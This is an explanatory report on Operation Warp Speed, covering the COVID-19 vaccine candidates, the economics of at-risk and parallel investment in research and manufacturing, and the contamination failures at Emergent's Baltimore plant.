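# Operation Warp Speed and buying research speed with parallel investment

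## What was Operation Warp Speed?

Operation Warp Speed was a 2020 United States government programme that aimed to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense (DOD) ran it jointly, while private companies developed and made the vaccines. The programme also covered treatments and diagnostic tests, but vaccines were the priority. By the end of October 2020, HHS had committed nearly five times as much money to vaccines as to treatments, according to figures in *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

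In December 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines, allowed the emergency use of two vaccines, only eleven months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Sceptics had doubted, with good reason, that anyone could work so fast. According to BioCentury, they pointed out that nobody had ever discovered, tested, manufactured and won approval for a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years, and that most vaccines took far longer.

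### The usual order of vaccine development

Developers normally take a vaccine through a set order of stages, described in GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). In the exploratory stage, researchers pick a target, a part of the pathogen that the immune system can recognise, and design a candidate vaccine around it. In the preclinical stage, they test the candidate in cells and animals to see whether it is toxic and whether it produces a protective immune response. In some of these tests, called challenge studies, they vaccinate animals and then expose them to the virus. Results in animals don't always hold in people, so three phases of clinical trials follow.

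| Phase | Usual number of volunteers | What researchers want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100, all healthy | Whether the vaccine is safe enough to go on with, and what side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | A few dozen to hundreds | Whether the immune system responds as hoped, which dose and schedule work best, and what the short-term side effects are |
| 3 | Several hundred to many thousands, including people at higher risk of infection | Whether the vaccine prevents disease, and whether further side effects appear in a large group |

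If phase 3 goes well, the company applies to the FDA for a licence. FDA staff review the trial evidence and the manufacturing process, so the company has to make some vaccine during development to show that its process works. It normally starts full-scale production only later. The FDA may require further studies, known as phase 4, after it grants the licence.

All this has typically taken ten years or longer, according to the studies that GAO cites. The reasons are partly scientific. Researchers give a new vaccine to a few dozen people before they give it to thousands, and a serious side effect can end the project at any point. But two vaccine companies told GAO that they also work in sequence to protect their money. Every stage is expensive, especially the late ones, and the results of one stage help a company judge whether the next is likely to succeed. Since many candidates fail, a company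 that waits for results avoids paying for trials and factories it will never need. Waiting also slows development. Company officials said that it can normally take months just to review the data from one trial phase before the next begins.

### Who ran the programme

President Trump announced the programme at the White House on 15 May 2020. News of it had leaked to the press at the end of April. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) dates the announcement to April, but Perna (2021), the Senate testimony of the programme's chief operating officer, gives the May date. HHS and DOD signed the memorandum setting out their partnership in June.

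Health secretary Alex Azar and defense secretary Mark Esper chaired the board. Under them were Moncef Slaoui, the chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, the chief operating officer. Slaoui had spent 30 years in the pharmaceutical industry and had worked on 14 approved vaccines, while Perna was an army general. Health officials led vaccine development, and defense officials worked with them on supply, production and distribution. The main bodies within HHS were the National Institutes of Health, which funds and conducts medical research; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medicines for public health emergencies.

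The FDA's place in this arrangement matters because it had to judge the vaccines that the other agencies were paying for. HHS listed the FDA as a partner in the June edition of its fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), but dropped it from the list in the December edition without giving a reason.

The Biden administration renamed the partnership the Countermeasures Acceleration Group in April 2021. The two departments dissolved it at the end of that year, and HHS took over its remaining work.

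### The goal, and how it shifted

The programme's best-known target was 300 million doses of vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine* quotes the May announcement as mentioning "substantial quantities" for Americans by January 2021. In June HHS went further and promised to deliver all 300 million doses by that month. By November the official goal had been softened to require only the "initial doses" by January, and HHS kept that goal in December.

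Whether the programme met its goal depends on which wording is used. GAO reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of 300 million. That clearly missed the goal as worded in June, but under the later wording the programme met the date for first doses and still had most of the production ahead of it. Slaoui had gone further than either version on the day of the announcement, predicting a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. BioCentury judged that forecast too high by an order of magnitude.

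### Six candidates on three platforms

More than 100 COVID-19 vaccines were in development in the spring of 2020. Officials picked 14 promising ones and planned to narrow them to about seven. They looked for candidates with good early data that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, and for companies that could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

They also wanted the vaccines to use different platform technologies, so that a fault in one would not make the whole effort fail. A platform technology is a reusable method of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the virus changes. The original plan had room for eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms, according to a passage from Slaoui and Hepburn (2020), *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, reproduced in *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* on the medical blog gutsandgrowth. The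 programme eventually announced support for six vaccines on three platforms. None used the fourth platform, a live virus that can still multiply in the body.

All six vaccines train the immune system on the same target, the spike protein with which the coronavirus enters human cells. They differ in how the protein gets into the body:

- The mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech and from Moderna, consist of a strand of genetic code inside a tiny particle of fat. The recipient's own cells make the spike protein from that code.
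- The viral-vector vaccines, from AstraZeneca with the University of Oxford and from Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, use an adenovirus to carry the code into the cell. Adenoviruses can cause the common cold, but scientists have altered these so that they cannot reproduce.
- The protein vaccines, from Novavax and from Sanofi with GSK, contain ready-made spike protein and an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

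None of these methods requires growing the coronavirus itself, which saved time and removed a safety hazard. GAO counted only the protein platform as proven, because the other two had never produced a licensed vaccine. HHS pointed out that Janssen's Ebola vaccine, which uses the same adenovirus technology, had received European Commission approval, so GAO's assessment of viral vectors is a little harsh.

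The table below gives each candidate's platform, the date its phase 3 trial began and its U.S. status a year after the first authorizations. The trial dates come mainly from HHS and the U.S. status from GAO.

| Developer | Platform | Doses | Phase 3 began (2020) | US status, 11 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 2 | 27 July | Authorized 11 December 2020; licensed for ages 16 and over 23 August 2021 |
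| Moderna | mRNA | 2 | 27 July | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | 2 | 31 August | Phase 3 findings announced; no authorization |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 1 | 22 September | Authorized 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 2 | September, in the United Kingdom | Phase 3 findings announced; no authorization |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 2 | Not in 2020 | No phase 3 findings; no authorization |

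### The year 2020 in order

The genetic sequence of the virus became public on 11 January. Moderna, which developed its vaccine with government scientists, gave it to the first trial volunteers on 16 March, nine weeks later and two months before Operation Warp Speed began. HHS had also started funding vaccines before the programme began, announcing $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's candidate on 30 March and up to $483 million for Moderna's on 16 April. The programme took over an effort already under way, so it does not account for all of the year's speed.

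After the announcement in May, the work was mostly scaling up. Moderna and Pfizer both began phase 3 on 27 July. The phase 3 trials were unusually large. AstraZeneca planned for about 30,000 volunteers in the United States, and Janssen for up to 60,000 in several countries. The FDA authorized the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine on 11 December, four and a half months after its phase 3 trial started. The first Americans outside the trials received it on 14 December, and the FDA authorized the Moderna vaccine on 18 December.

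The government's July agreement with Pfizer, worth up to $1.95 billion, was for making and distributing 100 million doses, which Pfizer would deliver only if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine. Unlike Pfizer, Moderna also had federal support for its trials.

### Efficacy, emergency use and money at risk

Both vaccines showed an efficacy of about 95 percent. Efficacy is a comparison between two groups in a trial. Some volunteers receive the vaccine and the others a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient, and researchers then count the cases of COVID-19 in each group, as *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) describes. The calculation is:

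efficacy = 1 − (share of the vaccine group who fall ill ÷ share of the placebo group who fall ill)

Suppose each group has 15,000 people, and 100 fall ill in the placebo group but only 5 in the vaccine group. The vaccine has prevented 95 of every 100 expected cases, so its efficacy is 95 percent. This does not mean that 5 percent of vaccinated people fall ill, since only 5 in 15,000 do in this example. Efficacy also depends on what researchers count as a case. The programme's trials mainly counted illness with symptoms, so their efficacy figures do not measure how well the vaccines prevented infections without symptoms.

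An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission from the FDA to use an unlicensed product during a declared emergency. By law, the disease must be serious or life-threatening, there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative, and the known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", which, as GAO notes, requires less certainty than a licence does. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA went beyond the legal minimum and asked for phase 3 results. The FDA can revise or withdraw an authorization if new data are unfavourable, and it expected manufacturers to apply for a full licence for every authorized vaccine.

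At-risk investment means spending money on a later step before an earlier step has shown whether the later step will be needed. In July 2020, for example, HHS committed $1.6 billion to large-scale manufacturing of Novavax's vaccine, in return for about 100 million doses, before the company had begun phase 3. If the trial had failed, the government would have owned about 100 million useless doses. It did not fail, but the vaccine still had no US authorization eighteen months after the agreement. Across all the candidates, the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

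### The claim to be tested

HHS's June and December fact sheets both say that doing the steps at the same time "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". Slaoui made a similar point when Simunaci quoted him in a Defense Department article, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, on separating "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". More precisely, the claim is that the programme took financial risk to save time and left the efficacy standard unchanged. The contracts confirm the financial risk. The claim about efficacy is harder to establish, because the legal test for emergency use is weaker than the test for a licence, so it depends on the evidence that the FDA chose to demand. GAO provided some independent support when it compared the six candidates with HHS's nine-step scale of vaccine development and found that the companies had generally followed traditional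 practice, with some adaptations. But it did not assess whether the vaccines met the legal criteria for authorization or licensing. "Product risk" also covers harms as well as efficacy, and the two December authorizations rested on a median of two months of safety follow-up, while a licence application typically has at least six.

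## Why does paying for several steps and candidates at once save time?

Operation Warp Speed paid for factories while the trials were still running, so that production of a successful vaccine would not be delayed while factories were built. It also backed several vaccines at once, in case any one failed. Fairly simple arithmetic shows when each approach is worth the money.

### Building early for one candidate

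Suppose a factory costs F and the vaccine has a probability p of succeeding. A buyer who waits for the trial result builds only if the vaccine works, and so expects to spend pF. A buyer who builds at once spends F whatever happens. The expected extra cost of building early is the difference, (1 − p)F. In return, with probability p, the vaccine arrives T months sooner. If each of those months is worth V, the expected gain is pVT. Building early therefore pays when:

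pVT > (1 − p)F, or V > (1 − p)F ÷ pT

Suppose a $1 billion factory would make a vaccine that has a 20 percent chance of success, and building the factory early would save six months if the vaccine works. Building early adds $0.8 billion to the expected cost and saves 1.2 months on average, so it is worthwhile if a month is worth more than about $0.67 billion, even though the factory will probably turn out to be useless.

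In May 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and Alex Tabarrok estimated that the US economy was losing $150 billion to $350 billion a month, according to *In the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine, We Must Go Big* (2020), Tabarrok's post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If a vaccine recovered only 1 percent of the lower figure, each month saved would be worth $1.5 billion, more than twice the break-even value.

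The same formula applies to a vaccine company, but V is much smaller because the company earns only what buyers pay for the doses. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, estimated that raising the world's vaccine capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but only about $30 billion in revenue to the manufacturers. So waiting can make sense for a company even when it is wasteful for the public. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, concluded that companies are unlikely to have enough incentive of their own to build capacity at the scale and speed society needs.

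The number of months saved, T, is the time it takes to build the factory or the time left until approval, whichever is shorter. If building takes six months and approval is ten months away, an early start saves six months. If approval is only three months away, it saves three, because the factory will still be unfinished when approval comes. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, in their *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), state this rule backwards, apparently by mistake, but the values they use follow the correct version. They considered six months reasonable for early 2020 and three months reasonable for the leading candidates later in the year. The longer the government waited to spend at-risk money, therefore, the less time that money saved.

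### Backing several candidates

If each of n candidates has the same probability p of success, and their failures are independent, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each candidate independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one working vaccine is 30 percent with one candidate, 66 percent with three and 88 percent with six. Each added candidate helps less than the one before, and the sixth adds only five percentage points. If one working vaccine is enough, the sixth factory is needed only when the sixth vaccine succeeds and the other five fail. By the break-even formula, a $1 billion factory that has this 5 percent chance of being needed and would save six months pays only if each month saved is worth more than about $3.1 billion, compared with $0.39 billion for the first candidate's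 factory.

It is optimistic to assume that vaccines succeed or fail independently, because those built on the same platform can fail for the same reason. Suppose a platform has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and each vaccine on a sound platform has a 60 percent chance of working. Each vaccine still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of getting at least one that works now depends on how the buyer spreads six candidates across platforms.

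| Six candidates, each with a 30 percent chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All on one platform | 50% |
| Three on each of two platforms | 72% |
| Two on each of three platforms | 80% |
| One on each of six platforms | 88% |

With a single platform, adding more candidates can never raise the total chance of success above 50 percent. According to GAO, Operation Warp Speed chose two vaccines on each of three platforms to hedge against problems with safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling. But using different platforms did not protect against a fault common to all six vaccines. They all targeted the spike protein, so all would have failed if immunity to it had not prevented disease.

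### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson worked out the idea decades before the pandemic at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He presented it in a memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), and in a 1961 paper. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the 1961 paper's main example, a new fighter aircraft.

The Air Force has several possible designs and does not know which is best. It can build and fly a prototype of any design for $10 million in 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good one needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it develops a good one if there is one and otherwise a poor one. The table gives the expected results. It also includes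 a strategy that Nelson did not consider, in which the Air Force tries up to three designs one after another and stops at the first good one.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

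Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it makes the Air Force less likely to get stuck with a design that costs an extra $50 million to finish. A third saves more time but raises the total cost slightly. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three the best number to build at once.

The example works because prototypes are cheap compared with full development. Nelson's memorandum recommends parallel projects mainly for the early, cheaper stages, when the technical advance is large and nobody knows which approach is best. Operation Warp Speed went well beyond this by keeping several vaccines going through phase 3 trials and factory construction, the most expensive stages. That was justified because saving a month was enormously valuable in 2020. The saving in development costs that Nelson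 found for a second prototype had little to do with it.

Scherer gives a wartime precedent for parallel work on that scale. In 1942 the US authorities were backing five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and they carried four of them into production. Officials changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. If they had chosen early and backed only the centrifuge, they would have lost that time.

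### When it is better to go one step at a time

Trying the fighter designs in turn is the cheapest strategy in the table and the slowest. It saves $7.6 million compared with building two at once but takes about 15 months longer, so it is the better choice if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about half a million dollars. In Scherer's wider calculations, the number of approaches worth running side by side rises as the project's benefits grow and as any single approach becomes less likely to succeed.

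The other reason to go slowly is that one result may help in choosing the next test. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models this for product design. Parallel tests finish sooner, but designers need more of them because they cannot use the result of one to plan another. The best mix of parallel and sequential tests depends on what a test costs, how long it takes and how much the designers already know.

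Suppose researchers are testing eight doses of a drug to find the lowest that works, and they already know that the highest does. If they start in the middle and go up or down after each result, they need three tests. If they test the other seven doses at once, they need seven. When each test takes a month, the parallel plan saves two months but requires four extra tests. That may be worthwhile in a pandemic, but it often isn't in an ordinary research programme.

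Scherer notes that teams working at the same time may help each other learn, which strengthens the case for parallel work. A buyer can also start some projects together and add more later if needed. In one of Scherer's examples, each approach has a 5 percent chance of success and the buyer wants a 95 percent chance overall. The cheapest plan over six periods starts with six projects and, as long as none has succeeded, adds 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 more. He found that modest departures from this schedule changed costs little, and in a related analysis that the total number of projects mattered much more than their timing.

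### How many vaccines should the government have backed?

Kremer, Athey, Tabarrok and their colleagues began advising governments early in the pandemic. Marginal Revolution's *AcceleratingHT* (2020) reports that in May 2020 they wanted capacity for 15 to 20 candidates before any had won approval. They expected most of that capacity to go to waste but thought it was worth paying for anyway. When news came in June that the programme had chosen five finalists, Tabarrok objected in Marginal Revolution's *Operation Warp Speed Needs to Go to Warp 10* (2020) that officials were narrowing the list too early. He thought all five were good choices and one would probably succeed, but he also wanted some long shots, because even a small chance of a very large gain is worth a lot.

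By August the group had a detailed model in which a vaccine succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. Ahuja and colleagues gave each level its own probability, based on historical data and conversations with experts.

| Level | Probability of no fatal problem |
|---|---|
| Any vaccine against this virus | 0.9 |
| The platform | 0.8 for viral-vector, protein, inactivated and attenuated vaccines; 0.6 for mRNA; 0.4 for DNA |
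| The subtype within the platform | 0.8 |
| The individual vaccine | 0.5 in phase 3; 0.32 in phase 2; 0.23 in phase 1; 0.14 before human trials |

Multiplying down the table gives an mRNA vaccine in phase 3, such as Moderna's or Pfizer's, a 22 percent chance of success. A viral-vector vaccine at the same stage has a 29 percent chance, and a protein vaccine that has not yet entered human trials has an 8 percent chance. These figures look low partly because success required the company not only to get a good trial result but also to win approval and reach large-scale production quickly.

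The first three levels make the vaccines' outcomes correlated. Two mRNA vaccines of the same subtype, both in phase 3, have a 32 percent chance of producing at least one success, compared with 39 percent if their outcomes were independent.

With these probabilities, a price of $10 for the capacity to make one course a year, and a saving of three months, the best portfolio for the United States contained 27 candidates. Their factories could have made 462 million courses a month if every vaccine had worked. Since most would fail, the expected output was 98 million a month, enough for the whole population in a little over three months. The capacity would have cost about $170 per person, or roughly $55 billion. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion, which also covered development and distribution.

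Twenty-seven candidates is far more than needed to be fairly sure of one working vaccine. The number is high because each additional success adds production, which shortens the wait for the people vaccinated last. The returns do diminish, since half the budget, spread over 18 candidates, would have bought 84 percent of the expected benefits. But the second half still paid for itself, costing $85 per person and bringing benefits of $148.

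The exact number of candidates is less reliable than the general conclusion. When the economists raised the price of capacity to $40, the best US portfolio shrank to 12 candidates. When they lowered it to $4, or assumed a saving of six months, it grew to 30. Two simplifications also favour a long list. The basic model keeps the price the same however much capacity a country orders, although many experts in 2020 believed there were hard limits on how much anyone could build in time. It also doesn't let buyers learn from the first vaccines before paying for later ones, which the economists acknowledge as a limitation. But they also assumed that better treatments and other measures would halve the harm from COVID-19 by the time vaccines arrived, which proved too optimistic and made early spending look less valuable than it was. In every version they tried, the best US portfolio still had at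 least twice as many candidates as the six the programme backed.

### What happened to the candidates

The model counts only vaccines that reached large-scale production quickly, so a fair date for comparison is January 2022, a year after the first authorizations. By then the US had authorized three of the programme's six vaccines, those from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen.

The two mRNA vaccines came first, although their platform had a lower estimated chance of success in the model than either of the other two. Production still ran into problems. Pfizer's contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020, but the company released only 16 million, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall*.

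The protein vaccines were the slowest, even though GAO considered their platform the only proven one of the three. Novavax's vaccine had an efficacy of 95.6 percent, on a par with the mRNA vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). But in February 2021 the company told GAO that it had not finished scaling up and validating its manufacturing process. Sanofi and GSK were further behind, with their vaccine still in early trials in March 2021.

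Janssen's viral-vector vaccine won authorization with an efficacy of 72 percent. AstraZeneca's, which used the same approach, did not, despite a similar efficacy of 70 percent and a $1.2 billion agreement for 300 million doses. Ahuja and colleagues attribute part of the AstraZeneca vaccine's trouble to differences between the factories that made it, which led to errors in the clinical trials and delayed approvals.

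Merck was one of the five finalists named in June 2020, but none of the programme's six vaccine candidates was Merck's. BARDA supported a vaccine Merck was developing with IAVI, a non-profit research organisation. The partners dropped it in January 2021 because it had not shown enough efficacy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

These results are a good argument for funding several vaccine platforms. A cautious official who had backed only the platform with the best record would have chosen protein vaccines, and would still have had no authorized vaccine a year after the first mRNA doses.

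They are weaker evidence about how many candidates to back. In January 2021, the economists thought their success rates had been modestly pessimistic. They had expected several outright failures but counted only one among the vaccines that had received substantial investment. Australia had signed a $1 billion contract for that vaccine, which the University of Queensland was developing, but the developers abandoned it because it caused false positives on HIV tests. The count does not include Merck's vaccine, and the economists added that most of the remaining candidates would probably arrive too late to matter in the pandemic, which is also a failure in their model.

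Ahuja and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the good results: luck, success rates that were higher than they had assumed, or a stronger correlation between vaccines. Vaccines that share the same risks tend to succeed together as well as fail together. In the model, two mRNA vaccines in phase 3 have an 11 percent chance of both succeeding, compared with 5 percent if they were independent. One pandemic is not enough to tell the three explanations apart.

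The economists also estimated how much time the at-risk spending saved. Without it, they calculated, the United States would have had enough vaccine to finish vaccinating its population in October 2021. With the capacity that the government and companies actually built in advance, the date was July, and with the capacity the economists recommended, it would have been March. The difference between July and March came from the capacity to make the vaccines that succeeded. The country had working vaccines by early 2021, but their factories could make only 450 million courses a year, while the recommended portfolio would have provided 1.05 billion.

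## What happened when factories started before the trials ended?

A company had to finish several jobs before it could deliver a dose, although the break-even formula treats a factory as a single purchase with a price and a building time. Companies would normally leave most of these jobs until they knew the vaccine worked. Operation Warp Speed moved this work into the trial period. By NPR's count, it assisted 23 factories.

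### From reserved plant to filled vial

Each company first needed somewhere to make its vaccine. Pfizer made its US supply itself, and GAO lists the contractors that the other five companies used. Moderna, for example, hired Lonza to make its vaccine in bulk, and Baxter and Catalent to put it into vials. Some contractors charged a fee to reserve space before they had anything to make.

The company then transferred its process to the contractor, whose staff had to learn to run it on their own equipment. They made practice batches, called engineering batches, which no patient would receive. They also had to validate the process by showing that the plant could make the same product every time. The bulk vaccine then went to fill-finish, where it was sealed into sterile vials or syringes. Finally, quality staff checked the doses before releasing them.

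Companies normally delay large-scale production until approval to limit their financial risk. But output generally builds up in stages, a company representative told GAO. Waiting for approval therefore delays supply by a few months while the company hires staff, validates its processes and scales up. Under Operation Warp Speed, this work overlapped with the trials. AstraZeneca's contractor began its first commercial batches in late July 2020, about a month before the company's US phase 3 trial started. Some manufacturing steps also overlapped with each other. In January 2021, AstraZeneca and Janssen were producing at commercial scale although they had only begun to validate their processes.

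Starting early didn't make the build-up any quicker. According to GAO, companies released an average of 8 million doses a week between December and mid-February, and 24 million a week between 22 February and 29 March. Output took more than two months after the first authorization to triple, even though the companies had been preparing since the summer. If they had started in December, the slowest part of the build-up would have come when the country had a proven vaccine but almost no doses.

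### Shortages of space, materials and people

Experts told GAO that most vaccine manufacturing capacity was already in use before the pandemic. Companies therefore had to build new capacity or take it from other products. Three industry groups said that fill-finish plants, which put vaccine into vials and syringes, were scarce, so bulk vaccine could pile up waiting to be packaged. Vials and pre-filled syringes were also in short supply.

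One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week. It had trouble getting chemicals, reagents and disposable reactor bags. It also struggled to find middle and senior managers, who are responsible for safety and quality on the factory floor. Even when equipment arrived, it did not always work. Paul Mango, a senior health official, told NPR about pipes that someone had connected in the wrong direction.

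The government's main legal tool was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets federal agencies put a priority rating on a contract. A supplier must then fill that order ahead of unrated ones if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. By December 2020 officials had given ratings to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies.

A priority rating moves a company ahead of others for scarce materials but doesn't increase the supply. Janssen representatives warned GAO that giving ratings to several vaccine companies at once could cause shortages of other life-saving medicines and encourage firms to stockpile. Programme officials also reported that the ratings were starting to crowd out other producers, including makers of seasonal flu vaccine. HHS replied that the main cause was worldwide demand, with manufacturers trying to supply more than 7 billion people from existing plants. Both accounts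 can be true, since priority ratings matter most when supplies are short.

Other measures did add capacity. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants and seven agreements to expand production, some with makers of glass vials and the nutrient liquid in which cells grow. Officials also worked with Catalent to add a filling line. To ease the shortage of skilled labour, the State Department sped up visas for engineers and technicians who install and certify foreign equipment. The programme also requested 16 defense staff to serve as quality controllers at two plants until the owners could hire their own.

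By March 2021, most of the companies said that supplies were not holding up production, and all six said the same about staff. But the supply chain was still fragile. A fire at a US factory delayed one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign plant forced production of the same material to move to another country.

### Deliveries against the promise

By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by the end of March. Five of the six companies were producing at commercial scale. The sixth, Sanofi, had delayed large-scale production because of its early trial results.

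Deliveries then caught up quickly. The total reached 226 million doses by 29 March, including some from Janssen, so Pfizer and Moderna had probably met their target or come close. At the March rate, the total would have passed 300 million around 20 April, two to three months later than HHS had promised in June 2020.

The contracts projected 55 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of 2020, fewer than Slaoui had forecast. Pfizer fell short of even that schedule. The company said that its suppliers took longer than expected to scale up, and that the trial result came later than planned, so it had to put more effort into making doses for the trial.

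The government learned of the shortfall late. On 10 November health secretary Alex Azar said on television that Pfizer would deliver about 20 million doses a month from the end of November. About a week later, Pfizer told officials it would miss its target for the year. Mango accused the company of concealing the truth, while Pfizer told NPR that there had been "full transparency". The other five companies let officials work inside their plants, but Pfizer had taken no development money and had not agreed to this. Officials visited its main vaccine factory only three times in 2020.

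### Emergent's plant in Baltimore

The programme's worst manufacturing failure happened at Bayview, a Baltimore plant owned by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions, even though defense staff were helping with quality control there. The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), written by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. It is hard on the Trump administration, but it is based largely on company emails, audits and briefings from the companies and the FDA.

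On 24 May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to keep capacity ready for COVID-19 vaccines. In July Emergent signed agreements worth $174 million with AstraZeneca and $482 million with Janssen's parent, Johnson & Johnson. Emergent would make both vaccines in bulk in the same building.

Emergent's plant was losing vaccine well before the contamination that made it notorious. In October and November 2020, it lost seven AstraZeneca batches to microbial contamination. AstraZeneca sent staff to help, and they partly blamed poor cleaning. In December, the plant lost about 30 million Janssen doses to microbial contamination and equipment failure.

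Then, in early 2021, the AstraZeneca virus got into a batch of Janssen vaccine. Johnson & Johnson detected a problem on 5 March, and Emergent told HHS on 26 March. The company's investigation found that the virus most probably got in through a batch of growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells. FDA inspectors checked badge records and security video, and the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published their report as an exhibit. A worker who weighed ingredients for that medium on 4 February had been in the AstraZeneca area earlier that day, with no record of a shower or change of clothing in between. Another worker had entered both production areas on 19 days and recorded one shower. The inspectors also saw staff drag unsealed bags of waste from the AstraZeneca area through a warehouse corridor.

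In April the government ended AstraZeneca production at Bayview and paused Janssen production. Emergent restarted in August, but the losses continued. In an August 2022 press release, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis put the total losses at 525 million doses.

| Vaccine and period | Batches started | Doses lost | Doses the FDA cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, July 2020 to April 2021 | 59 | 46 million rejected or abandoned; 60 million expired | About 15 million |
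| Janssen, November 2020 to April 2021 | 24 | 195 million rejected or abandoned | 165 million |
| Janssen, August 2021 to February 2022 | 15 | 225 million rejected or abandoned | None |

These are mostly amounts of bulk vaccine expressed as doses, not filled vials. The total may also count some AstraZeneca doses twice, because the expired stock included doses filled from rejected bulk vaccine. The public learned the scale of the loss only gradually. The first reports mentioned 15 million doses, and the figure had passed 85 million by the time the House Committee on Oversight and Reform published *Maloney and Clyburn Expand Emergent BioSolutions Investigation* (2021).

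No contaminated doses reached the public, according to McKnight's Senior Living, so the final checks worked, but the contamination reduced the vaccine supply. The loss mattered because in the spring of 2021 the government planned to have enough vaccine for all 265 million American adults by the end of May. Pfizer and Moderna's doses would cover only 200 million people, and officials were counting on 87 million doses from Janssen.

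The government had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract in November 2021. It did not ask for the money back, partly because some of the vaccine was usable.

### Haste, weak oversight or a bad plant?

Emergent BioSolutions blamed the rapid expansion, telling the FDA that "challenges will inevitably arise". This is partly true. Emergent reported in the summer of 2020 that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience. It began making AstraZeneca's vaccine before fixing the faults inspectors had found, and it brought in one of the two vaccines without assessing whether the building could decontaminate the extra waste.

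But the plant was in poor condition before the rush began. In April 2020, a month before the contract, BARDA found "substantial evidence" that Bayview was breaking manufacturing rules. An FDA inspection that month found inadequate training and poor separation between areas, the same weaknesses that caused problems in 2021. In June, Johnson & Johnson's audit criticised the plant's strategy for controlling viral contamination. Emergent's manufacturing chief wrote that he had been warning colleagues about quality "for a few years".

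The losses after the restart are further evidence that haste was not the main cause. Emergent had four months to fix the problems, and then lost all 15 batches it made. European inspectors who audited the plant in early 2022 found that contamination was still not under control.

Inspectors found the problems early and described them accurately, but their findings changed very little. Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official responsible for preparedness, told the subcommittee that nobody had informed him of the April findings before the award. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, admitted that his agency had assumed too much about Emergent's experience, and said it had given the company some leniency in February 2021. Emergent also made oversight harder. About an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant that month, its staff removed tags marking a possible quality problem from two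 containers, and they put the tags back afterwards.

The best explanation is that the Bayview plant was unfit, and that officials accepted it anyway because they urgently needed capacity. Their haste made the plant's existing weakness much more damaging. Officials had backed two viral-vector vaccines in case one failed, but both relied on Bayview for bulk vaccine, so the plant's poor hygiene disrupted both.

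### Planned and avoidable waste

Planners who start production before trials end should expect to throw some vaccine away. By April 2021 the government had contracted for 1.2 billion doses, including 500 million from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines had no US authorization. The cost of any doses that those companies made and the country could not use was the price of insurance, and the break-even formula already includes it.

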